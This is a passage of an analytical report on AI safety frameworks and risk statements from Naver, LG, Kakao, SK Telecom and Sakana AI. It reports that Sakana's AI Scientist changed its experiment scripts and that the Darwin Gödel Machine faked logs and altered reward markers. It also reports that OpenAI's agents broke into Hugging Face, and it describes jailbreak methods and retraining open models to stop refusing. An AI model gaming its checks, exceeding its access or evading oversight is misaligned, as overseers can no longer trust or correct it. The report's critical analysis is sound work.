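Under ASF Beta, an agent that searches Naver's shops, compares products and pays with the customer's saved card would count as a general-purpose system, and Naver's decision about releasing it would depend mainly on how much it needed guardrails. A version that only recommended products might need few, and Naver could then release and monitor it. If the agent could spend money, a criminal might trick it into buying from a fake shop, so Naver would have to hold it back until safeguards worked. If the model behind the agent counted as frontier AI, Naver would also check it for loss of control every three months.

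ASF 2.0 would direct the team to many more possible harms. The agent might reduce economic value for the user by buying the wrong product, or for the ecosystem by unfairly hiding small sellers. It might show worse offers to some groups of customers or recommend a heater that catches fire. The agent would probably fall in the general domain with a broad scope of use, so Naver would set safety measures before launch. Through CHEC 2.0, the team might require the agent to ask before every purchase above a certain price. The team would also watch for complaints and evaluate the agent again.

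The new version is clearly better for this product. With the 2024 matrix, Naver could determine that it should delay the launch, but the team had much less guidance on what to fix.

### A model that could help make a chemical weapon

Suppose Naver discovers that a new chatbot can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Under ASF Beta, the chatbot has a general purpose and a high need for guardrails, so Naver must withhold it until ordinary users can't access the dangerous ability. A specialised chemistry tool with the same ability would fall into the "Do not deploy" cell of the matrix. The framework doesn't set a level at which help becomes too much, so Naver would have to judge that itself, but once it had judged the danger to be high, the matrix would determine whether it could deploy the system.

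ASF 2.0 covers this danger under the life and physical safety of members of society, but its matrix handles it poorly. The strictest treatment applies only to special domains, and a general chatbot is unlikely to belong to one. Naver would instead class the chatbot as a "notable" risk, the same level as the shopping agent, and set suitable safety measures in advance. A sensible team would surely include blocking all advice on nerve agents among those measures, but the framework does not require Naver to keep the chatbot off the market if the blocking fails.

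The matrix could also underrate the risk of a specialised tool. Breadth of use is a fair guide to the impact of a shopping agent, because a mistake that costs each customer a little does more harm when there are more customers. But a single user who succeeds in making a weapon can do serious harm. A chemistry tool with 50 users has a narrow scope, and if Naver also rated its impact as low, it could launch the tool and respond to problems later. A careful assessor would rate the impact as high, but the matrix doesn't mention weapons, so it wouldn't prompt her to consider them.

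ASF 2.0 would also be less useful if Naver let outsiders download and run the model themselves, because there might be no Naver service to review.

### How the two versions compare with the Seoul commitments

The following table treats the commitments as applying to Naver in full. Naver could object, as Samsung could, that it has no frontier model.

| Commitment | ASF Beta | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
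| Publish a framework on severe risks before the Paris summit | Yes, nearly eight months early | Severe risks are not its focus |
| I. Assess risks across a model's life | Mostly | Partly, across the life of a service |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Barely: a "high risk" cell with no measurable level | No |
| III. Say how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Partly: guardrails and restricted access | Barely: measures that suit each service |
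| IV. Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | Partly: a ban on some releases | No |
| V. Keep improving the methods | Yes | Yes |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Mostly | Yes, with a dedicated centre |
| VII. Be open about how the company carries this out | Partly | Partly, with a promise of regular reports |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play | Mostly: universities, users and a public contest | Mostly: outside experts advise on evaluations and key decisions |

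The sixfold rule only sets when Naver examines a model. It doesn't define which findings would be unacceptable, so it isn't the risk threshold that clause II requires.

If both versions are in force, Naver meets more of the commitments than Samsung does, though it lacks a measurable threshold and a promise to stop development. If ASF 2.0 has replaced ASF Beta, Naver's safety commitments have weakened since 2024, and it would match Samsung on thresholds and halting, the two clauses that matter most for extreme risk.

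### What independent raters found

The most detailed independent rating is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers then at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each criterion a score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard), and vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One or two researchers made the first judgements, and two more checked them for consistency.

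Naver's 2024 framework scored 10 percent and ranked eleventh, ahead of only Cohere's at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Anthropic's ranked first with 34 percent.

| Part of the assessment | Naver | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 7% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% |
| Governance | 18% | 20% |
| Overall | 10% | 18% |

Naver did best on governance, where Stelling and colleagues credited it with a clear role for a board committee and a committee that advises management. It scored 25 percent for covering the known risks, but zero for explaining why it left others out and zero for measurable thresholds. They also found that Naver mentioned only a few safeguards and did not connect them to particular risks.

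Naver's score of 10 percent is measured against a deliberately demanding standard, so it does not mean that Naver is doing a tenth of what it should. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. The researchers judged documents, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. They also could not check whether the processes described in those documents worked. The ranking is more informative than the percentage, but a gap of one or two points, such as the one between Naver and Magic at 11 percent, could be due to the researchers' judgement.

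The study predates ASF 2.0. The researchers listed two of Naver's strengths as its clear schedule for evaluating models, by time and by performance, and its relatively well-defined procedure for deciding whether to release a system. ASF 2.0 contains no such schedule and no ban on release. If the same researchers scored ASF 2.0 alone, Naver might gain some credit for its AI Safety Center but would probably lose credit for its evaluation schedule and release procedure.

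METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the 2024 framework, but METR warns that a place on the list is not an endorsement.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had welcomed the Seoul commitments, asked to meet Naver in November 2024 because it was building safety systems and using them in development, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Meets 'AI Four Kings' Bengio... Strengthening Cooperation for 'Safe AI'*. The newspaper reports his interest only as hearsay, and wanting to learn how Naver works does not mean he approved of the results.

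### What Naver's executives have said

Naver's executives have spoken about the dangers of AI in much milder terms than the company used in its 2024 framework. When Naver launched the framework, its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said that HyperCLOVA X had shown how culture, geopolitics and local understanding "not only influence AI's performance but also its safety". She connected this with Naver's plan to build sovereign AI with other countries, and hoped for an ecosystem in which different cultures and values "coexist securely".

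Choi has a point, since a filter that works in English may miss an insult or a coded request in Korean. But culture doesn't change the recipe for a nerve agent or the danger of a system that people cannot shut down. Her statement supports testing models in local languages and gives other governments a reason to buy from Naver. It does not address the disempowerment of humanity, although the opening lines of the press release that quotes her mention it.

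She came closer to discussing extreme risk in an undated speech. CoinGeek's *Naver Corp to double down on AI investment in South Korea*, a less reliable source, reports that she called AI a "game changer" that "also stirs up several concerns" and spoke of misuse by bad actors and of data breaches. Misuse can include weapons, but the article does not attribute that example to her.

In his reported remarks to the Seoul summit, Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, promised a framework but said little else about how the company would handle severe risks.

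The people who run Naver's safety work have talked mostly about putting principles into practice. Park Woo-cheol, a Naver lawyer, presented CHEC at the United Nations in Geneva in December 2024. He said that without an understanding of the situation on the ground, ethical principles "can become trivial stories", according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*. Song's July 2026 presentation also emphasized real services and the people who use them. Song gave it two months before Amodei called on the industry to pace its development, so it does not reflect Naver's view of his proposals.

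## What have LG, Kakao and SK said about AI risk?

LG has published a longer and more detailed list of AI dangers than Naver or Samsung. The list includes chemical weapons, attacks on power grids and AI systems that extend their own reach without permission. But LG's main safety test only measures how its models answer questions about such dangers. In September 2026, the heads of its AI laboratory did not join the American calls for a slower pace. Kakao and SK Telecom have described their work on AI risk mainly as running services responsibly. In Seoul, all three companies signed only the milder Business Pledge.

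### LG's principles and yearly report

LG announced AI ethics principles in August 2022 covering humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. Under safety, LG promises to verify its systems rigorously and prepare for "unintended risks". Under accountability, it writes that its AI should operate "in line with the intention of the human", which is close to what safety researchers mean by alignment.

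These principles are too general to commit LG to much, so its yearly reports on how it applies them are more useful. The first came out in January 2024, according to LG AI Research's *“Accountability Report on AI Ethics” Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress* (2024). The latest, LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), came out on 19 February 2026. In its foreword, the lab's two heads, Lee Hong-lak and Lim Woo-hyung, warn of "winner-take-all dynamics", in which a few early movers collect the rewards of AI and everyone else comes to depend on them. This worry is about money and power, and it is also an argument for LG to build its own models. The foreword does not mention weapons or loss of control, though the appendix covers both.

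LG puts its research projects through a five-stage ethical impact assessment. Each project's team describes the project in a survey, turns possible problems into concrete scenarios and chooses a remedy for each. It then gives every remedy a priority, a deadline and a person in charge, and finally records whether that person carried it out.

In 2025, LG's teams found 219 potential risks in about 60 projects. The previous report had counted 229 in 70 projects, according to Asia Economy's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*. About 60 percent of the 2025 risks concerned data, such as training data that did not represent the people a system would serve, or data that LG might have no right to use. To check for copyright problems, LG built an AI agent to trace the origins of 2,852 supposedly free datasets, and concluded that it could safely use only 605 of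 them in commercial models.

The teams had carried out 82 percent of their remedies by the end of the year's projects. LG attributes the rest mainly to postponed projects and work carried over to a later phase. Such a delay is reasonable for a biased dataset, but it would not be if a model helped people make weapons.

LG plans to reorganise the assessments around levels of risk from 2026, citing the European Union's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act. Min (민, 2026) reports in *LG AI연구원, '2025 AI 윤리 책무성 보고서' 발간* that LG will sort all research projects into two groups. This could help with projects like EXAONE Discovery. Nam (2026) reports in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* that EXAONE Discovery screened 420,000 substances in a day and picked out one that might prevent hair loss. The same method could in principle rank molecules by how poisonous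 they are, so the project deserves harder questions than LG's model for finding defects in factory components.

### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control among LG's 226 categories

In 2025 LG drew up its own list of AI risks, the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, or K-AUT. It has 226 categories in four domains.

| Domain | Categories | An everyday risk | An extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Invasion of privacy | Biological weapons |
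| Social safety | 75 | Encouraging drunk driving | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; attacks on power grids |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | Exploiting the cost of private tutoring | None that clearly qualifies |
| Future risk | 36 | Inventing false trends | Self-replication; evasion of human oversight |

LG therefore names both kinds of extreme risk. Its five categories of risk from AI agents include agents that secretly coordinate with one another, act beyond their authority, or expand "their capabilities or persistence without human authorization". LG published the categories almost five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the first two describe that incident quite well. Naver, by contrast, left loss of control out of the framework it published that July.

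Some of LG's definitions are less clear about who is to blame. LG defines evasion of human oversight as the risk of AI "being used to" get around monitoring, which suggests misuse by a person who wants to escape supervision. An AI that avoids supervision for its own reasons would fit better under self-replication or acting beyond authority.

LG also has a category for AGI, which uses the phrase "existential risks" and covers AI that promotes or speeds up AGI development without adequate safety measures or alignment research. LG's chatbot would presumably fail if it wrote an essay urging companies to skip their safety tests. This is an odd way to handle the danger, because the companies most likely to build AGI recklessly would do so without a chatbot's encouragement.

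K-AUT is mainly a way to sort and grade models' answers. LG wrote five criteria for each category on the list and counts a response as inappropriate if it breaks any of them.

### How LG tests its models

LG has its own staff and outside organisations attack its models. They ask the model to play a role, lead it towards a harmful answer over a long conversation, or disguise a request by using unusual characters or switching languages. LG then trains the model on the weaknesses they find.

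To measure the result, LG built a test called KGC-Safety. It has 2,260 items, ten for each of the 226 categories. They range from naive questions to multi-turn attacks in several languages. LG's report shows that the test covers all four domains, although Min describes it as a test of 226 Korean issues, such as the dispute over the Dokdo islets.

The scores below come from that report and from LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the download page for the model LG released in July 2026. The second test, ROK-Fortress, assesses safety "in geopolitically sensitive contexts", according to LG AI Research's announcement of the model. Higher scores are better, and a dash means neither document gives a figure.

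| Model | KGC-Safety | Its future-risk part | ROK-Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 99.8 | – | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 96.1 | 95.0 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 90.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 92.0 | – | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | – | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.0 | 62.5 | – |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 69.3 | – | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 54.7 | – |

LG's models do very well on KGC-Safety, as expected, because LG wrote the categories, trained its models on weaknesses found by using those categories, and then wrote the test from the same list. LG nevertheless reports the results under the heading "Independent Validation". The other companies did not prepare their models this way, and their developers may never have considered some of the matters raised in the Korean questions.

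The first K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on KGC-Safety, LG's own test, but only 60.9 on ROK-Fortress, so a model can be nearly perfect on LG's test and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. K-EXAONE 2.0 improved by almost 29 points on ROK-Fortress, which is better evidence of progress than its 3.7-point gain on KGC-Safety. However, it leads Qwen3.5 on ROK-Fortress by only 3.4 points.

The overall score also doesn't show how a model did on the items that matter most for extreme risk. The totals in LG's report match a simple average across items, so ten items about weapons of mass destruction count as much as ten about the burden of private tutoring. A model could fail all ten weapons items and still score 99.6. If LG used the same 2,260 items for K-EXAONE 2.0, the model's score of 99.8 means it gave four or five bad answers. Even so few would be alarming if they were instructions for a nerve agent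 rather than poor answers about tutoring.

A more serious limitation is that KGC-Safety measures only whether a model refuses to help. It doesn't measure how much help the model could give, which is what Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on. This matters especially for LG because an open licence lets anyone download and modify K-EXAONE 2.0. Someone with the right skills could train it to stop refusing and then use whatever abilities it already had. On the download page, LG forbids malicious use, but it has no practical way to enforce this on other people's computers.

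Questions are an even weaker test of loss of control. A model may correctly explain why an AI should not copy itself to another machine, then copy itself anyway during a long task because a copy would help it finish. To find out whether a model would do this, LG would have to give it tools and a realistic opportunity, and watch what it did. LG's description of KGC-Safety does not include such a test.

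### What LG's leaders have said

Lim came closest to discussing loss of control in January 2026, when he told ZDNet Korea (지디넷코리아) that AI had become an autonomous actor that sets its own goals and chooses its own tools (*임우형 LG AI 연구원장 "AI, 이제 실행의 시대…신뢰가 성패 가른다"*). He said that as agents take on more work, making them reliable is becoming "the top priority" (translated from Korean). He proposed using other agents to check the results, and using technology that lets people review and control an agent's decisions along the way.

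Lim was talking about factories and offices, where an agent might order the wrong parts, and he did not suggest that agents could threaten society. But his second remedy would also help with larger dangers. The first is less dependable, because an agent cannot check another if it joins in the misbehaviour, as many of OpenAI's agents did that July.

LG's chairman, Koo Kwang-mo, has put more emphasis on speed. He told about 40 heads of LG companies that moving fast on AI matters more than having a "perfect plan", according to The Korea Herald's *LG chief urges speed in AI transition*. He wanted them to start where AI could make even a small difference to the business and build on the results. He was warning managers against delay in adopting AI, which doesn't show that he is indifferent to catastrophe.

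The laboratory's heads addressed the slowdown on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. Lim acknowledged the concern that very fast development could change society abruptly. "But I think AI development must still continue," he said, as Seo (서) reported in Korean. He wanted people to think hard about how to use AI well and how society could absorb it.

In Nam's English report, Lee said, "I haven't seen any evidence that companies are really slowing down." He expected spending on computing and research to keep growing. In Seo's article, Lee is making a forecast about the large technology companies, though the headline presents his forecast as a declaration by LG that it may speed up but will not slow down.

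The two reports also differ on what Lee said about releasing models. In Nam's version, Lee says other companies "are becoming more cautious" because of model risks and cyberattacks. In Seo's, he says he takes their leaders' calls for a slowdown to mean that releases need a little more care. Neither statement is quite a promise by LG, although Lee seems to approve of the caution.

Lee's distinction between development and release makes sense for misuse, since criminals generally can't use an unreleased model, but it works less well for loss of control. Agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, so care at release would have come too late to prevent it.

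Eight weeks later, LG opened access to K-EXAONE 2.5, which it said performed more than 70 percent better than the July model across 24 of its own tests. The scores printed in The Korea Times cover automation, web browsing, coding and other practical work, but not safety. LG offered this model through its own platform, where users need a key. LG can therefore cut off someone who misuses the service, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy of K-EXAONE 2.0.

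### Kakao's safety initiative and filters

Kakao announced its AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, at its developer conference on 23 October 2024. The initiative is a set of guidelines that apply to an AI system from design to later updates and cover risks "caused by both AI and humans", according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024). Kakao lists its three parts as ethics principles, a risk management cycle, and risk governance.

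Kakao's two sources of risk resemble the division between loss of control and misuse that Naver had used in its framework four months earlier, but they are much broader. Risks caused by AI include a chatbot inventing a court ruling, and those caused by humans include a teenager using the chatbot to insult a classmate. Kakao's wording could also cover a rogue AI or a terrorist, but on its own it is weak evidence that Kakao was planning for either.

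Kakao also trains its staff with cases from its own services, and regards past ethical problems as "important learning assets". This is a good way to reduce frequent mistakes that do limited damage. It is less suited to extreme risks, because a company needs to prevent the first catastrophe and has no earlier one to learn from.

Kakao's most concrete contribution is Kanana Safeguard, a set of three filters that it released on 27 May 2025. Each detects a different type of risk, and developers can download them for free, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Releases Free Models to Block Harmful Content in Generative AI*. Financial News (2025) reports that Kakao was the first Korean company to release such filters as open source.

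This kind of filter is a separate AI model that sits between the user and the chatbot. It checks the user's message for danger and the chatbot's reply for breaches of the service's rules, and the service can block either. Kakao says it wanted a classification of risks suited to Korean users and hoped other Korean organisations would benefit too. A small company that builds a service on someone else's model could add the filters without retraining anything.

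Filters can reduce misuse if they recognise the dangerous request, but they protect only the services that install them. Someone who downloads a model to do harm will leave the filter out. Filters are also a poor defence against loss of control, because an agent can break into a server using commands that each look like ordinary computer work, without writing an offensive sentence.

In January 2025 Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean government's AI Safety Institute, said it would begin building a risk management system that year with Kakao, LG AI Research and Naver. Even AI companies "do not fully understand the hidden dangers within AI", he said in Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, an English translation of a Korean interview.

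### SK Telecom's rules for its AI services

In 2024, SK Telecom set out AI principles called "T.H.E. AI", short for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics AI". That October, it turned them into a code of conduct, added the code to its company regulations, and had all employees pledge to follow it, according to Asia Economy's *SKT Presents 'Responsible AI' Code of Conduct*. The stated purpose was to make AI reliable and stable so that the company could carry out its business strategy.

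Eom Jong-hwan, who heads the environmental, social and governance division, called the code a "stepping stone for our advancement into a global AI company", Mobile World Live reported. He was presenting good governance as a commercial advantage. It can be one for a telephone company, since customers who trust it with their calls and locations may be more willing to trust it with AI.

In September 2025 SK Telecom opened an internal website, the AI Governance Portal, where employees check each AI service against a list based on the service's level of risk. Asia Economy's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'* reports that the process includes a self-assessment by the business team. The team knows its service best, but it also wants to launch it, so it may underrate a problem that would cause a delay. The company also analyses opportunities alongside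 risks in this process. That is sensible for a customer service bot, but for a risk of mass casualties, a company needs a limit that no business opportunity can outweigh.

SK Telecom has also sought outside approval. It showed its principles and the portal to officials from the United Nations human rights office and discussed human rights in AI with them, according to Asia Economy's *Introduction and Discussion of SK Telecom’s Proprietary AI Governance Principles*. It also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom gets certified by international AI management system standard*. Certification is evidence that a company has an organised way of managing AI, but it does not establish whether one of its models could help someone write malicious software.

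On 22 January 2026, the day the AI Basic Act took effect, SK Telecom began a staff campaign called "Good AI". The campaign gave employees a simple summary of the law and their privacy duties, according to Digital Today's *SKT launches Good AI internal campaign to share AI Framework Act details*. SK Telecom often mentions privacy, reliability and compliance when describing its work, which are everyday concerns for a company with millions of subscribers.

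This approach fits the services SK Telecom runs better than it fits A.X K2, because developers who download that model can build things that never pass through the portal.

Kakao's initiative and filters date from 2024 and 2025, and SK Telecom's campaign from January 2026, so they cannot show how either company reacted to the July break-in or the September appeals. Because they are corporate policies, they also do not show what Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a, or SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, personally thinks about superintelligence.

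The table sorts the three groups' statements by the risk that each one names most clearly.

| Group | Statement | Kind of statement | Risk named most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG | Yearly report and K-AUT, February 2026 | Company document | Everyday harm, misuse and loss of control |
| LG | Lim's interview, January 2026 | Spoken remark | Loss of control, on the scale of a workplace |
| LG | Lim's and Lee's remarks, September 2026 | Spoken remarks | Abrupt social change; misuse, through cyberattacks |
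| Kakao | AI Safety Initiative, October 2024 | Company document | Risks from people and from AI, in general terms |
| Kakao | Kanana Safeguard, May 2025 | Released software | Everyday harm, through harmful content |
| SK | "T.H.E. AI" and code of conduct, 2024 | Company document | Everyday harm, through unreliable AI |
| SK | Governance portal and "Good AI", 2025 and 2026 | Internal procedures | Everyday harm, through breaches of privacy and law |

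## What have Sakana AI and other Japanese developers said about AI risk?

Sakana AI, a Tokyo research company, builds AI systems that carry out research and rewrite their own code, so its experiments bear more directly on loss of control than most of the services the Korean companies run. Its researchers have disclosed that some of these systems got around limits or checks that people had set. Sakana treats such behaviour as the central engineering problem of its work, and it is building more capable versions of the systems. In 2024, the telecoms company NTT and the publisher of the Yomiuri newspaper gave a more frightening warning that social order could collapse, but they were worried about false information and lost trust rather than loss of control.

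### Systems that do research and rewrite themselves

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in 2023. Ha, the chief executive, used to work at Google. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ito, the chairman, began his career in Japan's foreign ministry, according to Sakana AI's company page. Toyo Keizai's October 2026 video interview with Ha, *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地*, puts the company's value at about ¥400 billion.

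Sakana has improved The AI Scientist, its automated researcher, since 2024. In 2025, a paper written by the second version passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference. Workshops usually accept weaker papers than the main conference does, so this is stronger evidence of competence than of brilliance. Nature published the research behind the system in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms*.

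The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes its own code. It is named after a theoretical machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. Three of the paper's five authors listed Sakana as an affiliation.

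The DGM starts with one coding agent, made of an existing language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later.

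Over 80 rounds, the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, from 20 to 50 percent. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The researchers also tested one version without self-improvement and another without the archive, and both did worse.

The DGM could not retrain its language model or change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues described both changes as future work, so neither restriction was meant as a permanent safety limit. A 2026 successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two systems from other researchers who took up the idea. One guides its search by how whole lines of descendants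 perform, and the other changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Changed scripts and faked logs

The developers of The AI Scientist let it modify experiment code in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and set a fixed time limit on each run. The system changed the scripts that ran its experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents this as a case of an AI breaking out of its constraints.

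The DGM's developers reported in 2025 that it had interfered with the evidence about its own performance by faking its tools' logs and altering markers that its reward depended on. A faked log can make it look as if an agent has tested its code when it hasn't.

Both systems were searching for changes that would produce better results, and changing the measurement can do that as well as changing the work. Neither needed a wish to escape. Such shortcuts are common in AI, but they matter more in a system that improves itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher test score is a better programmer and will therefore write a better next version. If an agent raises its score by faking evidence, the program will choose it as a parent more often, and its descendants may inherit the trick.

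Nobody was hurt in these experiments, and people noticed what had happened. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in a sandbox under human oversight and recorded each change it made to itself, so they could trace a fault to the version that introduced it. These precautions are sensible for 80 rounds, but they would be harder to rely on if a system made thousands of changes a day, because someone has to read the record.

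Ha also discussed this kind of problem in an early 2025 interview listed on Sakana AI's blog, which covered a mistake in one of the company's papers and, in the words of the headline, "AI's cheating problem" (translated from Japanese). Later that year, the company described building a more robust benchmark for its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for graphics chips. Publicising embarrassing results like these gives outsiders better evidence than publishing only principles.

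### A model that judges its own work

Sakana made its most direct statement about the dangers of self-improvement on 12 October 2026, alongside a method called Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS). In MASS, a single language model solves tasks as a team of virtual agents, searches for better ways to organise the team, and judges which arrangement worked best. The researchers then train the model on the best team's work and repeat the cycle.

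The researchers ran two cycles on an open model with 27 billion parameters. Sakana AI's *Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence* (2026) reports that the model's score per unit of text it produced was then 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's on four research benchmarks. A model could achieve part of this efficiency gain by writing less. The researchers had trained the model only on examples of solving tasks, but it also became better at organising the team and judging results.

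MASS removes a check that the DGM had, because a model in MASS grades its own work instead of being scored on benchmarks that people wrote. The announcement warns that "shared blind spots could allow mistakes to be accepted as progress" and that training could then reinforce them. It calls for careful study of such systems, and for ways to detect these failures and intervene.

This is a warning about loss of control, although Sakana does not use the phrase. The researchers describe how people could lose the ability to correct a system even if it never escaped, because the only judge able to follow the work would share the system's faults. They also found that the speed of improvement may depend more on how well the model reorganises the team than on how well it judges. This is worrying for safety because a loop could run quickly even with an unreliable judge.

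The announcement names four Sakana researchers and their collaborators from the University of California, Berkeley, but not Ha, Sakana's chief executive. It is therefore evidence that people inside Sakana take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence of what Ha thinks.

### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab and Anthropic's warning

In early June 2026, Sakana AI opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. In recursive self-improvement, or RSI, an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build an even better one. Within days, Anthropic published a warning about the same technology. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that full RSI "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*). They thought companies should consider slowing or pausing frontier development, and Clark complained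 that he had a gas pedal but no brake.

Sakana's announcement is mostly about benefits. It sets out four phases: models designed for agents, an AI Scientist that uses them, RSI, and "Democratized AI", in which countries and institutions without enormous data centres can build their own advanced systems. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on and begin "an autonomous self-upgrade cycle".

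The announcement does discuss failures that Sakana saw over two years of work: self-modifications that passed tests but failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. Sakana calls these "the central engineering problem" of the field. According to Riethmüller in *AIs that program themselves*, the company also promises to publish its results, including negative ones, and to build verifiable safety mechanisms into its self-improvement loops.

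These promises would be more useful if Sakana also said what result would make it stop. It could promise to halt a loop whenever an agent alters the system that scores it, and to restart only after outsiders have examined the cause. The DGM experiment produced behavior that would have triggered such a rule.

The most important open question about Sakana's plan is how much human oversight remains in the third phase. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that much of the fear of RSI is too broad, because developers have long used AI to improve AI. But it still says that letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight would be a bad idea. An "autonomous" upgrade cycle could fit that description, or it could mean that agents do the work and people approve each new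 version.

The DGM's co-senior author Jeff Clune, who isn't at Sakana, has defended such research at more length. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers, but gives three reasons for going on: superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, someone will build self-improving AI anyway, and the same methods can find and fix weaknesses in AI models.

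The third reason is the strongest, because automated testing can find faults that people would miss. The second is weaker than it looks, because even if self-improving AI is inevitable, it could be delayed, and a few more years might give researchers time to solve problems like the one MASS exposes. Clune also co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence, so he stands to gain if the work continues. Still, he states the danger openly and weighs it against the benefits, which Sakana does not do in its announcement.

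### The case for smaller and national models

Ha made Sakana's case for a different route to advanced AI at the company's symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026. According to Sakana AI (2026), he called foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products, one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history. He thought Japan should not simply add more data and computing power. He argued that intelligence comes from constraints, since brains, language and culture all developed under scarcity.

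He illustrated this with an experiment from about ten years ago, in which an AI designed a two-legged robot. When Ha made the AI keep the body small and save energy, it produced a robot that walked like an insect. Without those limits, it produced a giant with no brain that fell over towards the goal.

Ha concluded that an AI needs constraints to develop a brain. The AI in his story also scored well without doing what its designer intended, much as the DGM did with its logs. Limits on size and energy ruled out the falling giant, but constraints do not solve the general problem, since The AI Scientist worked under time limits and changed its scripts.

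Ha divides Japan's AI sovereignty into three parts: pre-training, which builds a model from scratch; post-training, which adapts a model to Japanese values; and orchestration, which combines the world's frontier models with Sakana's own. Sakana already sells a post-trained model, Namazu, and an orchestration system, Fugu. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes the system as a language model that decides when to pass work to other models and how to combine their answers.

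Sakana has some evidence that its methods save computing power. Its program ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimisation problems after trying only 150 candidates. ALE-Agent, which writes algorithms, won a programming contest against 804 human participants using $1,300 of computing. But in announcing the RSI Lab, Sakana gave two explanations for ALE-Agent's win that are hard to reconcile. It credited the win partly to "massive inference-time scaling", meaning heavy computing while the agent worked on the problem, but a few paragraphs later claimed that the agent won "not by burning more inference".

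A larger difficulty is that Sakana's best-known results depend on models that other companies trained at great expense. The DGM modified itself with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on Polyglot its agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. A search that needs few attempts is cheap only if someone has already paid to train a model that makes good ones. Sakana announced at the symposium that it would begin pre-training its own language models, and it hopes to release a small one, provisionally called Sawara Small, in spring 2027. Until it improves one of its own models, it will not have shown that the whole process of RSI can work on a national budget.

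Riethmüller also doubts that RSI will cancel out the advantage of huge data centres. According to Hyperdimensional, METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Some sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster. If computing explains most of the progress, Sakana's route will be harder than Ha hopes.

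If Sakana succeeds in making self-improvement work on modest equipment, governments would struggle to find every laboratory doing it, whereas they can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Rules that treat the amount of computing used in training as a warning sign, as Naver's 2024 framework does, would also miss more systems. Sakana describes widely available self-improvement as "a public good rather than a *winner-take-all* asset", and it has a point, because a few companies or governments with sole control of very powerful AI could abuse it. But wide availability would also give the technology to more people who might be careless or malicious, and Sakana doesn't discuss them in its announcement's account of the fourth phase.

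### What Sakana's leaders have said about extreme risk

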